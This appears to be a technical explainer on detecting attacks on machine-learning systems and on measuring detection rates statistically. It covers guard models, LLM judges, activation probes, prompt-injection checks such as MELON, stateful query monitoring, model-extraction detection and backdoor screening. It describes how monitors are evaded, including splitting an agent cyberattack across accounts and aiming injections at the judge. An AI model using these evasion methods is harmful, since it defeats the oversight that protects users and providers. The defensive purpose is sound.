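A neural network turns a picture into lists of numbers, called features, one layer at a time, and its last layer uses them to choose a label. Pictures with the same label usually have similar features. An altered picture may look normal to a person but have features that ordinary pictures with its label almost never have. The best-known detector of this kind is now history, but its score is still in use. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training pictures through the network and record the average features μ of each class, along with a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A new picture x with features f(x) gets the score

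M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of class c, so taking the maximum selects the nearest class. M is zero at the centre of a class and falls as the picture becomes more unusual, so the detector raises an alarm when −M is above the threshold.

Suppose a network has only two features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that they usually rise and fall together. Measure both from the average of the nearest class. For a picture at (a, b), the squared distance is

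(a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36.

A picture at (2, 2) scores 4.4 and one at (2, −2) scores 40, although both are the same straight-line distance from the centre. Each feature of the second picture is unremarkable by itself, but the combination is very rare. If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one normal picture in nine is at least as unusual as the first, and about one in 500 million is at least as unusual as the second. A threshold of 9.2 would flag 1 percent of normal pictures.

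The full detector computes this score at several layers and combines the results with weights learned from examples of attacks. It also shifts each picture slightly towards the nearest class before scoring it, which helps separate normal pictures from abnormal ones. The basic score takes very little extra compute because the network already computes the features, but the shift requires a backward pass through the network to find the gradient, and then another forward pass.

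Lee and colleagues tested whether weights learned from one simple attack would work on others. On small colour photographs, the AUROC for one stronger attack was 95.8 percent with weights learned from that attack and 93.9 percent with weights learned from the simple one. For another attack, it fell from 91.6 to 78.1 percent. (The paper's introduction presents the 95.8 as a detection rate, but the results list it as AUROC, which is a different thing.)

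This detector measures how unusual an input is, so a harmless but unusual input, such as a photograph from a new type of camera, may set it off. It will miss an attack whose features resemble those of normal pictures, and an attacker can design one that does. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), detection fell from 100 percent to zero once the attack took account of the detector.

### Disagreement between an image and a simplified copy

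Many adversarial examples depend on tiny, exact changes to pixels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, remove such detail by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and then check whether the classifier changes its mind. If g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible labels, the score, as *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) defines it, is the sum of the absolute differences:

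score = |g(x) − g(squeeze(x))|₁.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 90 percent probability of being a speed-limit sign and 10 percent of being a stop sign. For the smoothed copy, the probabilities are 20 and 80 percent. The score is the sum of the two changes, 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. An ordinary picture whose probabilities move from 95 and 5 percent to 92 and 8 percent scores 0.06.

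If the detector simplifies the picture in two ways, the classifier runs three times, which roughly triples the computation. The owner does not have to retrain the classifier. In static tests, Xu and colleagues reported detection rates of 98 percent on handwritten digits and 85 percent on two collections of photographs, at a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent.

The detector will miss any attack that survives the simplification. Stickers on a road sign, for example, are large blocks of black and white that smoothing would barely change. Some detectors for language models similarly alter the prompt slightly and check whether the response changes. Text is harder to alter safely, because changing a few characters can turn one account number into another.

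### Text patterns and guard models

The text detector that needs the least computation is a list of patterns, which are phrases and structures from earlier attacks. It needs no model and can check an email almost instantly. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the patterns in his own open-source tool on 8,276 attack prompts from three collections that he had not used to design it. The patterns detected about 92 percent of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions and about 99 percent of those that asked it to send data out, but only 35 to 45 percent of subtler injections without such wording. They may miss an instruction that an attacker rephrases or writes in another language.

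A guard model replaces the list with a classifier trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. It scores each message with its estimated probability of being an attack. Because it learns from many wordings of the same attack, it handles paraphrases better than a list does. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, released in 2025, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, small enough to check every message. Other guard models are full-sized language models, which take longer to run and cost more. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are also guard models.

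A guard may check inputs, outputs or both. An input guard can stop an attack before it reaches the main model, but it has to predict what effect the text will have. An output guard can check the response itself, however the attacker obtained it, so it is suitable for blocking dangerous instructions in a chatbot's answer. It is less suitable for catching the false payment detail in the email assistant example, because a sentence saying that a vendor has changed banks looks ordinary, and a guard that receives only the summary cannot detect that the change is false. An output guard also delays all or part of the answer until the check is finished.

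Guards learn which words tend to accompany attacks, but harmless text can contain those words too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods so they can watch out for them. This problem explains the 31 percent false-alarm rate on security-related prompts in Shire and Kim's test. A guard may also miss a technique that was absent from its training data.

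### A language model as judge

Instead of training a guard, the owner can give a general language model a written policy and ask it whether a conversation breaks the policy. This requires no labelled attacks, and the owner can change the policy by editing a paragraph. The model can also assess the whole conversation, so it may detect a gradual attack such as Crescendo. However, it adds the cost and delay of another model call, often a long one.

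Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge to score each agent's session for signs of a cyberattack. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per session, it caught essentially all the attacks contained in one session. They then built an attack in which one model divides the job among other agents on separate accounts, giving each what looks like an ordinary engineering task. The judge caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier attacks on agents. The attack was still useful after the work was split, since the directing model solved 37 to 40 percent of a set of difficult security exercises with the other agents' help and none alone.

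A more capable judge might pick up fainter clues in each session, but a judge that reads sessions one at a time lacks the evidence to detect a harmful purpose that appears only when they are combined. The judge is also a language model reading text that an attacker wrote, so the attacker can aim an injection at the judge as well as at the assistant.

### Probes on internal activations

Each layer of a language model produces activations as it processes a prompt, equivalent to the features in an image classifier. A probe is a small detector that takes these activations as input instead of the text. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may represent them differently from harmless ones even when their wording is disguised, which would let a probe detect them.

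Zhang and colleagues describe two probes that work in different ways. HiddenDetect first finds the direction r in which the activations tend to point when the model is about to refuse. For a new prompt it takes the activations h at the final word or word fragment and computes

cos(h, r) = h·r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It raises an alarm if the similarity exceeds a threshold. HSF joins the activations for the last few words at the last layer into one long list and feeds them to a small trained classifier, which returns a probability between 0 and 1. The Mahalanobis score works here too. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of legitimate prompts, using the square root of the squared distance, which ranks prompts in the same order.

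A small probe adds very little computation because it reads activations the model has already produced. But using one requires access to those activations. A company that rents a model through an API normally receives only text and perhaps some probabilities, so it cannot use a probe unless the provider offers one.

A probe at one layer can miss signs that appear at another. Zhang and colleagues' detector, MTK, follows a prompt through all the layers. At each layer it ranks the harmless reference prompts closest to the new one, then looks for an unusual sequence of ranks. In their tests, jailbreaks tended to start near openly harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. On the 2023 model Llama 2 7B, MTK flagged 95 percent of jailbreaks, 5 percent of ordinary prompts and 2 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words. Older probes did much worse once attackers optimised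 against them.

Jailbreak probes check a model's activations for patterns that harmful requests produce, but an indirect injection may not contain a harmful request. For example, an injection might tell an email assistant to forward a file, which is a normal task for it, so the activations may show no sign of refusal. A company worried about injections would need a probe trained on injections.

### Checking whether a document contains instructions

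Two detectors for agents try to measure the effect of an injection directly. The first gives a separate language model a small task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret word, followed by the suspect document. The detector raises an alarm if the model's answer lacks the secret word, because an instruction in the document has probably diverted the model. With an ordinary invoice, the model should still repeat the word.

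DataSentinel, published in 2025, improves this check by training the separate model to be unusually easy to divert. The training is a game in which an attacker looks for injections that leave the known answer intact, and a defender adjusts the model so that these injections disrupt the answer too. The check adds one model call per document, though the model can be much smaller than the assistant.

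The check can detect instructions only if they disturb the test. An email that falsely states new bank details but doesn't tell the model to do anything will probably pass, because the lie is aimed at the employee. Harmless emails may also contain instructions, such as a request to reply by Friday, and the check has to tolerate these to keep the false-alarm rate usable.

MELON, also from 2025, looks at what the agent does. It lets the agent work normally and then runs it again on the same retrieved material, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. If the user asked for a summary of an invoice, the second run has no reason to send a file. If both runs try to send the same file to the same address, the instruction must have come from the material, so MELON raises an alarm when the two runs take similar actions. (Munirathinam describes the rule the other way round, with a block when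 the runs diverge. That would flag a great deal of normal work, since an agent usually acts differently when its task changes.)

The second run roughly doubles the cost of the agent's model calls, and it adds delay if the agent waits for the comparison before acting. In exchange, detection depends much less on the injection's wording. Because MELON compares actions, it is likely to miss an injection that only changes a sentence in the summary, as in Barracuda's example. It can also miss an injection that works only in combination with the user's real request, because the second run lacks that request. And if the user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in a colleague's email, the agent may well take the same actions in both runs, causing a false alarm.

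### Similar queries over time

All the detectors so far judge one input, conversation or task at a time. In a black-box attack on an image classifier, the final adversarial example may look harmless, but the attacker usually sends thousands of almost identical pictures while searching for it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting this search instead of the final example.

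Their detector uses an encoder E, a network trained to give similar-looking pictures similar short lists of numbers, even after a small rotation or shift. For each new picture x, it finds the k most similar earlier pictures x₁ to x_k from the same account and computes

average distance = (1/k) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖.

This detector raises an alarm when the average distance is small, whereas the Mahalanobis detector flags pictures that are too far from the others. Chen and colleagues set the limit so that it would flag 0.1 percent of the training pictures if they arrived in random order. The owner has to encode each picture, store the results and search them. Because an alarm closes the account, Chen and colleagues measure success by how many accounts an attacker uses up before finding an adversarial example.

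This method cannot detect an attack developed without querying the target model. An attacker may develop the picture on a substitute model and send only the finished version, which leaves no history to compare. Keeping a separate history for each account also helps an attacker who can spread queries across many accounts.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addressed the second problem by comparing queries from all accounts. It cuts each picture into short overlapping stretches of pixel values and turns each stretch into a hash, a code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A small set of these codes serves as the picture's fingerprint. Nearly identical pictures share many codes, so the detector can look up matches in a table instead of comparing whole pictures, and the average search time does not grow with the number of stored queries. The owner clears the table every day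 or two to limit storage.

Blacklight detected most of the attacks it was tested on after two to six queries, while the attacks needed thousands to succeed. One attack, which starts from a different picture, took up to about 40 queries on average to detect. Li and colleagues also found that Blacklight flagged over 90 percent of the queries in most attacks, compared with less than 2 percent for the detector by Chen and colleagues, which cleared its history after each alarm. The share of queries flagged matters if the attacker can carry on from another account.

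Later attackers kept their queries just different enough to avoid detection. Feng and Hooda (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, raised attack success against such detectors from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Tightening the detector creates more false alarms, because harmless pictures can be very similar too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the example of successive frames from a security camera. Its method keeps a loose similarity check and adds a second test. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the classifier's probabilities should follow a pattern over time that camera frames lack. Together, the two tests detected all the attack sequences with a false-alarm rate of at most 6 percent, while an earlier detector caught 97 percent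 with a false-alarm rate of 42 percent. Six percent would still be far too high for a busy service if a person had to review every alarm.

### Similar requests across accounts

Text is harder to compare than pictures, because attackers can reword a prompt freely and thousands of honest people may ask for help with the same homework. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployed classifiers still mostly judge each query alone.

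Brown and colleagues built a monitor for distributed attacks that keeps a history of requests. An ordinary judge scores each request. An embedding model turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the monitor adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. When a cluster has enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a second language model reviews a selection of them together and assesses whether they belong to one attack. The second model also examines single requests that look suspicious but not bad enough to refuse.

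Comparing a request with cluster averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every past request, and the second model runs only occasionally. Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99 percent of traffic, and detection about 30 percent earlier in a distributed attack. The advantage shrank as they added harmless traffic, which is a concern for a large provider because it would have much more traffic than their simulation.

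The same design can interrupt someone who keeps revising a jailbreak. When Sabolić and colleagues blocked whole clusters, the success rates of two automated attacks fell from 77 percent to zero and from 80 percent to 9 percent. Attacks adapted to the clustering, however, reached success rates of up to 100 percent. Blocking a cluster also blocks every honest user whose question falls into it. An attacker can therefore disrupt the service by getting a popular, harmless topic blocked, and the false-alarm rate in normal traffic does not show how many users this could shut out.

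### Signs of model extraction

Extraction queries may be neither harmful nor especially similar to each other. A campaign to copy a model's mathematical ability will send many different mathematics problems, so the detector has to compare whole batches of traffic.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, embed 1,500 queries at a time and compare them with past harmless traffic using maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In its squared form, this is

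MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within normal traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If the average similarity is 0.5 within each group and 0.5 between them, the result is zero, as it should be for two samples of the same traffic. If the new queries resemble one another more, at 0.7, but are no closer to normal traffic, the result rises to 0.2. The owner sets the threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other, which requires no attack examples.

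Liu and colleagues report these detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent:

| Attack queries in a batch of 1,500 | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 75 (5%) | 59.0% |
| 150 (10%) | 93.7% |
| 375 (25%) or more | 100% |

PRADA, an older detector adapted to the same test, detected only 78 percent of batches that consisted entirely of attack queries. The Mahalanobis distance did better than MMD on the batches with the smallest share of attack queries, detecting 70.5 percent of them, but it had a false-alarm rate of 14.2 percent.

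Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested MMD on logs of public chatbot conversations. Its false-alarm rate was 11.6 percent, although the threshold was meant to allow 1 percent. Liu and colleagues drew their harmless test batches from the same collections as their reference traffic, while Khilar used traffic from later weeks, when people's interests had changed. Khilar's higher figure is probably closer to what a provider would see.

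Khilar also explains why better statistics have limited benefit. Honest users form groups too, because students share assignments and companies run the same script from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive honest group that week. Khilar's detector checks whether a set of accounts has shifted towards the same topics at the same time, giving less weight to how strongly each account favours a topic. In a final test on 17 weeks of held-out data, it caught campaigns hidden among natural-looking prompts in 50 to 96 percent of weeks, depending on the campaign. One weekly calculation took about 0.2 seconds on a modest graphics processor.

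But the attacker's 50 accounts made up between 14 and 50 percent of the accounts in those tests. They would make up only 0.05 percent of 100,000 accounts, and Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable at shares of 2.5 percent or less. The method also can't be used to distinguish theft from testing. In Khilar's trials of an earlier version, groups of accounts running a standard mathematics test set off the alarm in about 80 percent of weeks. A campaign that relays real customers' requests may leave no difference in the queries to detect.

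Providers therefore look beyond the text. Anthropic identified the distillation campaigns by correlating IP addresses and technical details of the requests. The accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent their traffic in coordinated patterns. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. CyberInsider reports that in September 2026 US security agencies told providers to watch for signs including business-sized traffic from consumer subscriptions, new accounts that hit their usage limits immediately, and automated activity around the clock. Each sign has innocent explanations, and a careful attacker can avoid some of the signs, but doing so costs money or slows the distillation.

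Account details and queries work well together as evidence. When Khilar assumed that account details had already exposed 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, comparing those accounts' queries with everyone else's recovered 96 to 100 percent of the whole campaign. The conditions were favourable, because the size of the campaign was known and the threshold was set on the same weeks being tested.

### Screening training data

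Poisoned training data calls for a check before the model goes into service. Some poison makes the model less accurate. Other poison creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small mark in a picture, and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a backdoor because their inputs do not contain the trigger.

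The first screen checks where the data came from. If the email company retrains its detector on messages that users mark as harmless, it can limit how many examples any one sender contributes, remove near-duplicates and have someone review labels that contradict an older model's confident predictions. These checks take fairly little effort and would make a flood like the one against Gmail's spam filter harder. They do little against a few plausible examples from many accounts.

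A second screen uses features. In the spectral-signature method that Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, the owner trains a model on the suspect data, takes all the examples with one label and finds the direction v in which their features vary most. Each example gets the score

((f(x) − μ)·v)²,

where μ is the average for that label. Poisoned examples often share something that the others lack, namely the trigger, so they tend to lie far out in this direction. The owner removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again. If the owner expects at most 50 poisoned messages among 5,000 and removes the top 75, at least 25 harmless ones go as well. The main expense is training twice, which is bearable for a spam filter but not for a large language model. If the poisoned examples do not stand out in the features, the screen may remove only harmless data.

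An owner who bought a finished model has no training data to screen, so they have to examine the model itself. For each label, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest change that would make a classifier assign that label to any input. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, that change may be a trigger. The search takes a lot of computing power and suits small, fixed triggers in image classifiers. It is much harder to apply to a language model, where the trigger could be any phrase or topic and the harmful behaviour could be almost anything.

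Detectors that learn from recent traffic can also be poisoned. Khilar found that slowly expanding an attack campaign during the weeks used to set the thresholds sharply reduced every tested detector's detection rate, in two cases to nearly zero. Comparing recent traffic with an older reference sample might reveal this drift, but with more false alarms as legitimate use changes.

### How layers combine

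Since each detector misses something, owners usually run several. Suppose two detectors each miss 5 percent of attacks and the company blocks a message if either one flags it. The share that gets past both is

joint miss rate = first detector's miss rate × share of those misses that the second detector also misses.

If two detectors each miss 5 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Suppose instead that 40 of 1,000 attacks use a technique that defeats both detectors, and each detector also misses ten of the other 960 at random. Each still misses 5 percent, but on average about 40 attacks get past both, so the joint miss rate is 4 percent, 16 times the rate under independence. If a single technique accounts for all the misses of both detectors, the second detector adds nothing and the joint miss rate is 5 percent. That rate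 would rise as more attackers adopted the technique.

Experiments suggest that different detectors miss some of the same attacks. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three image detectors that different researchers had designed separately. An attacker who knew about all three could evade the combination by changing the picture only slightly more than was needed to evade the strongest detector alone. Examples that fooled one defence often fooled others.

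A small test by Munirathinam is more encouraging. An attack designed to evade a detector of sudden changes in writing style cut that detector's detection rate from 100 percent to zero, but the tool's full set of detectors flagged all 20 altered inputs. Without the trained classifier, the set flagged 14. The attack targeted only one detector, though, and an attack on the whole set might do better. In another test with 50 new business documents, the set without the classifier caught 22 of 30 injections and flagged two of the 20 harmless documents.

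It makes sense to combine detectors that use different evidence, such as a guard model, which checks the wording, and MELON, which compares actions. To measure how much their misses overlap, the owner has to run both on the same attacks and count those that neither flags, because the joint miss rate can't be calculated from their separate rates.

False alarms combine as well. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and their false alarms are independent, blocking mail that either detector flags would block 1.99 percent of harmless mail, almost 20,000 messages a day for the email assistant. Requiring both detectors to flag a message cuts this to about 100 a day, but lowers the detection rate from 99.75 to 90.25 percent if the misses are independent too. Nearly half of the blocked messages would then be attacks. Mail about computer security would probably set off both detectors,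 so the number of false alarms would be higher than 100.

Owners often save money by running detectors in sequence, so that an expensive detector examines only what a cheap one flags. Suppose a language-model judge costs a tenth of a cent per message. Judging a million emails a day costs $1,000, but judging only the 2 percent that a small guard model flags costs $20. The judge never receives an attack that the guard misses, so the detection rates multiply. If the guard flags 98 percent of attacks and the judge recognises 97 percent of those, together they detect 95 percent. If each detected 95 percent of the attacks it received, the pair would detect only about 90 percent.

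The table summarises the choices for an owner deciding which detectors to combine.

| Detector | Signal | Running cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Unusual features inside the model | Very low; more with the gradient step | Attacks with normal-looking features |
| Feature squeezing | Changed prediction on a simplified copy | One more model run per copy | Changes that survive simplification |
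| Text patterns | Known phrases and structures | Almost none | Paraphrases and other languages |
| Guard model | Resemblance to labelled attacks | Low to moderate, depending on size | Techniques absent from its training data |
| Language model as judge | Breach of a written policy | A full model call per check | Attacks split across sessions; injections aimed at the judge |
| Activation probe | The model's internal response to a prompt | Very low, but needs access to the model | Attacks that leave no sign at the layers it reads |
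| Hidden-instruction check (DataSentinel) | Failure of a task with a known answer | One small model call per document | False statements without instructions |
| Comparison of two runs (MELON) | Same action without the user's request | About twice the agent's model calls | Changes to text only; injections that depend on the request |
| Query similarity (Blacklight) | Near-copies of earlier queries | Storage and a quick search | Attacks developed on a substitute model |
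| Clustering across accounts | Related suspicious requests | An embedding per request and occasional model calls | Attack queries spread over many topics |
| Traffic comparison for extraction | Shift in the mix of topics | Embeddings and a periodic calculation | Small campaigns and relayed customer requests |
| Account details | Shared payments, addresses and timing | Low, but needs records and investigators | Accounts with no visible connection |
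| Training-data screening | Suspicious sources or shared features | Low for source checks; retraining for feature checks | A few plausible examples; models bought without their data |

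## Measuring the detection rate on known attacks

Testers usually measure a detection rate with a static test, and the calculation is a single division. Most of the effort goes into building a list of attacks similar to those the system's owner worries about and working out how much of the score could be due to chance.

### Preparing and running the test

Suppose the email company wants to know whether its detector flags at least 95 percent of injected messages before the assistant acts on them. It collects examples from its own incident records, public datasets and contests such as LLMail-Inject, and records the source, date and technique of each. The mix of sources affects the score. If 700 of 800 messages come from one public dataset, and the detector flags 98 percent of those but only 80 percent of the rest, the overall detection rate is 95.75 percent. If real attacks were split equally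 between the two groups, the rate would be 89 percent. The company should decide what mix of attacks it expects, then either choose its examples to match or weight each group's detection rate accordingly.

Next, the company removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a program can list the most similar pairs for a person to review. Copies left in the list can inflate the score, as they did in the Model Context Protocol audit. The company also removes any message that the developers used to train the detector.

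Two people then independently check that each remaining message is an attack. If 15 of 300 supposed attacks are harmless, a perfect detector scores 95 percent, while one that flags everything scores 100 percent.

Before the run, the company writes down the detector's version, the threshold, the number of attacks and the pass mark. It sends the attack messages along the same path as real mail, with the same attachments, formatting and length limits, because a detector that works on clean text may fail on an instruction at the end of a long attachment. An attack counts as missed if the detector times out and the assistant reads the message anyway, or if the alarm is late, so the log has to record times.

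The report should give counts, for example "285 of 300 flagged, 95 percent interval 91.9 to 96.9". It should also give the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, the sources of the attacks, and the number of misses for each attack technique.

Once the developers have studied the misses, the list loses much of its value as a test. They can fix all 15 and score 300 out of 300 on the next run, even if the detector is no better at catching other attacks. A company that plans to test repeatedly should keep some attacks back or collect new ones for each round.

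### The interval around a score

Another 300 attacks drawn from the same sources would probably give a slightly different score. An interval shows which true rates fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's interval is a good standard choice. If the detector flags a share q of n attacks, the interval is

(q + z²/2n ± z·√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Over many tests, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time. Many people use the simpler q ± 1.96·√(q(1 − q)/n), but it works badly near 100 percent. For a detector that flags 59 out of 59, it gives an interval with no width at all, as if 59 attacks could prove perfection.

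If a system detects 285 of 300 known attacks, it scores 95 percent, but the Wilson interval runs from about 92 to 97 percent, so the score does not establish a true rate of at least 95 percent. China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets its pass mark for refusals at 95 percent. On a 300-item test with that pass mark, a system with a true rate of 93 percent would pass about one time in ten, and a system with a true rate of exactly 95 percent would fail more than four times in ten.

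Selective reporting makes lucky passes much more common. If a developer tests seven versions of a detector, each on a separate list of 300 attacks, and each version's true detection rate is 93 percent, there is a 53 percent chance that at least one version detects 285 or more. A customer who sees only that result cannot tell that it was the best of seven.

### How many attacks are enough for 95 percent

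To support "at least 95 percent" with 95 percent confidence, the company needs a test that a detector with a lower true rate would pass at most 5 percent of the time. Suppose it allows no misses. A detector with a true rate of 95 percent flags all n attacks with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. If the company allows one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one:

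0.95ⁿ + n · 0.05 · 0.95ⁿ⁻¹.

This probability drops below 5 percent at n = 93. With two misses allowed, it takes 124 attacks to get below 5 percent. The table adds two larger tests and shows how often a good detector would pass each one.

| Attacks | Misses allowed | Lowest passing score | Chance of passing if the true rate is 97% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
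| 59 | 0 | 100% | 17% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 98.9% | 23% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 98.4% | 28% | 87% |
| 286 | 8 | 97.2% | 51% | over 99% |
| 630 | 22 | 96.5% | 80% | almost 100% |

The small tests are valid, but they often fail detectors that meet the 95 percent target. A detector with a true rate of 97 percent, for example, would fail the 59-attack test five times out of six. The company needs about 630 attacks for an 80 percent chance of showing that such a detector exceeds 95 percent. If the true rate is 96 percent, it needs about 2,700, because the required number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the target. A developer who wants to pass a 95 percent test with fewer attacks should therefore aim for a true rate of 98 or 99 percent.

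Adding attacks after a miss makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a company starts with 59 attacks, adds 34 more after one miss and another 31 after a second. Each stage matches a row in the table, but a detector with a true rate of 95 percent now has three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from under 5 percent to about 9 percent. A company that wants to stop early should use a sequential test, which is designed to allow for repeated looks at the results.

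### False alarms and the rule of three

The same reasoning gives a quick limit for events that never happen in a test. If an event has probability p and does not occur in n independent trials, the largest p that still fits the result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

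If a vendor reports no false alarms on 1,000 harmless messages, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or about 3,000 false alarms a day for the email assistant. To support a claim that the rate is within the company's limit of 0.01 percent, the test would need about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. It would need about 47,000 with one false alarm and about 63,000 with two.

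A detector can easily fail the 30,000-message test by bad luck. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.005 percent, half the limit, it will average 1.5 false alarms and have only a 22 percent chance of having none. With 200,000 messages and up to 12 false alarms allowed, its chance of passing rises to 79 percent. The larger sample is only a fifth of the company's daily mail, so it is easy to collect. But it will contain about 20 real attacks, so somebody has to read each flagged message to decide whether it is an attack or a false alarm. Drawing the messages at random from several weeks would be better than taking five hours of one day's traffic, because mail changes with the time of day, the end of the month and the company's current projects.

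### Attacks that resemble one another

All these sample sizes are correct only if each attack provides independent evidence. Attack collections often contain many versions of a few techniques, and a detector that misses one version is more likely to miss the others. The same happens with harmless mail, where one newsletter sent to 500 employees may cause 500 false alarms or none.

Survey statisticians handle this problem with the design effect. Suppose the list consists of groups of m similar attacks, and the results for any two attacks in the same group have correlation r. If v is the variance of a single result, the variance of a group's total is

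m·v + m(m − 1)·r·v = m·v · [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of attacks by it gives the number of independent attacks that would be equally informative. For 300 attacks in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 attacks are about as informative as 158 independent ones. The interval for a score of 95 percent then widens from 91.9–96.9 percent to about 90.4–97.5 percent, and the no-miss test would need roughly 112 attacks instead of 59.

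With a correlation r of 0.1 and an average miss rate of 5 percent, a detector that misses one attack in a group has a 14.5 percent chance of missing another from that group, almost three times the average. If the attacks in each group were identical and always got the same result, r would be 1 and 300 attacks would give as much information as 30 independent ones.

Large groups of related attacks make the estimated detection rate especially imprecise. When groups differ in size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of attacks. With one group of 100 versions of the same template and 200 unrelated attacks, m is 34. At a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attacks give only about as much information as 70 independent ones. The company would do better to keep ten versions of the template and use the time saved to find new attacks.

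Nobody knows r beforehand, but the tester can estimate it from the results. Alternatively, the tester can use a bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the detection rate each time. The middle 95 percent of those rates form an interval that accounts for the grouping. The bootstrap needs perhaps 30 or more groups, and the interval still applies only to techniques like those on the list.

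### What an attack success rate estimates

The company's other target limits the attack success rate against the whole system. The sampling error is similar, but the rate is harder to define. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often do not support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger.

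Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attacker achieves a goal drawn at random from some population of goals. To define that probability, the tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals the population contains and what the attacker can do. In the experiment, a judge stands in for the definition of success and a list of harmful requests stands in for the population. Two rates can be compared meaningfully if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each experiment measures its own probability accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Adding patients would narrow the confidence intervals but would not fix the comparison.

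Chouldechova and colleagues find that a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues mistakenly compared success rates that measure different things. The paper reported rates of 89 percent for a new jailbreak and 31 percent for an established one, GCG, against Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method left the request unchanged but generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed that one. GCG spent 500 steps optimising an addition to the request and then received a single response. Even if each response had only a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 would almost certainly succeed, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show that the new method is better. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 attempts taken from its 500 steps worked.

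They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. Using the same 100 requests on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, they generated 49 responses per request under each setting. The average success rate for a single response stayed around 20 percent, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked, and repeated attempts turned those small chances into large ones. This is another example of the effect of unequal goals, since many attempts with the same average success rate achieve more goals when the chances are spread more evenly.

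Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per goal, with a baseline in which the plain request got one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts too, at a high temperature, against Llama 2 7B Chat. The success rate was 83 percent. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88 percent, with a margin of error of 4 points, and most of the others were below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but simple repetition seems to explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success. Anyone who reports an attack's success rate over 50 attempts should report the same figure for plain repetition.

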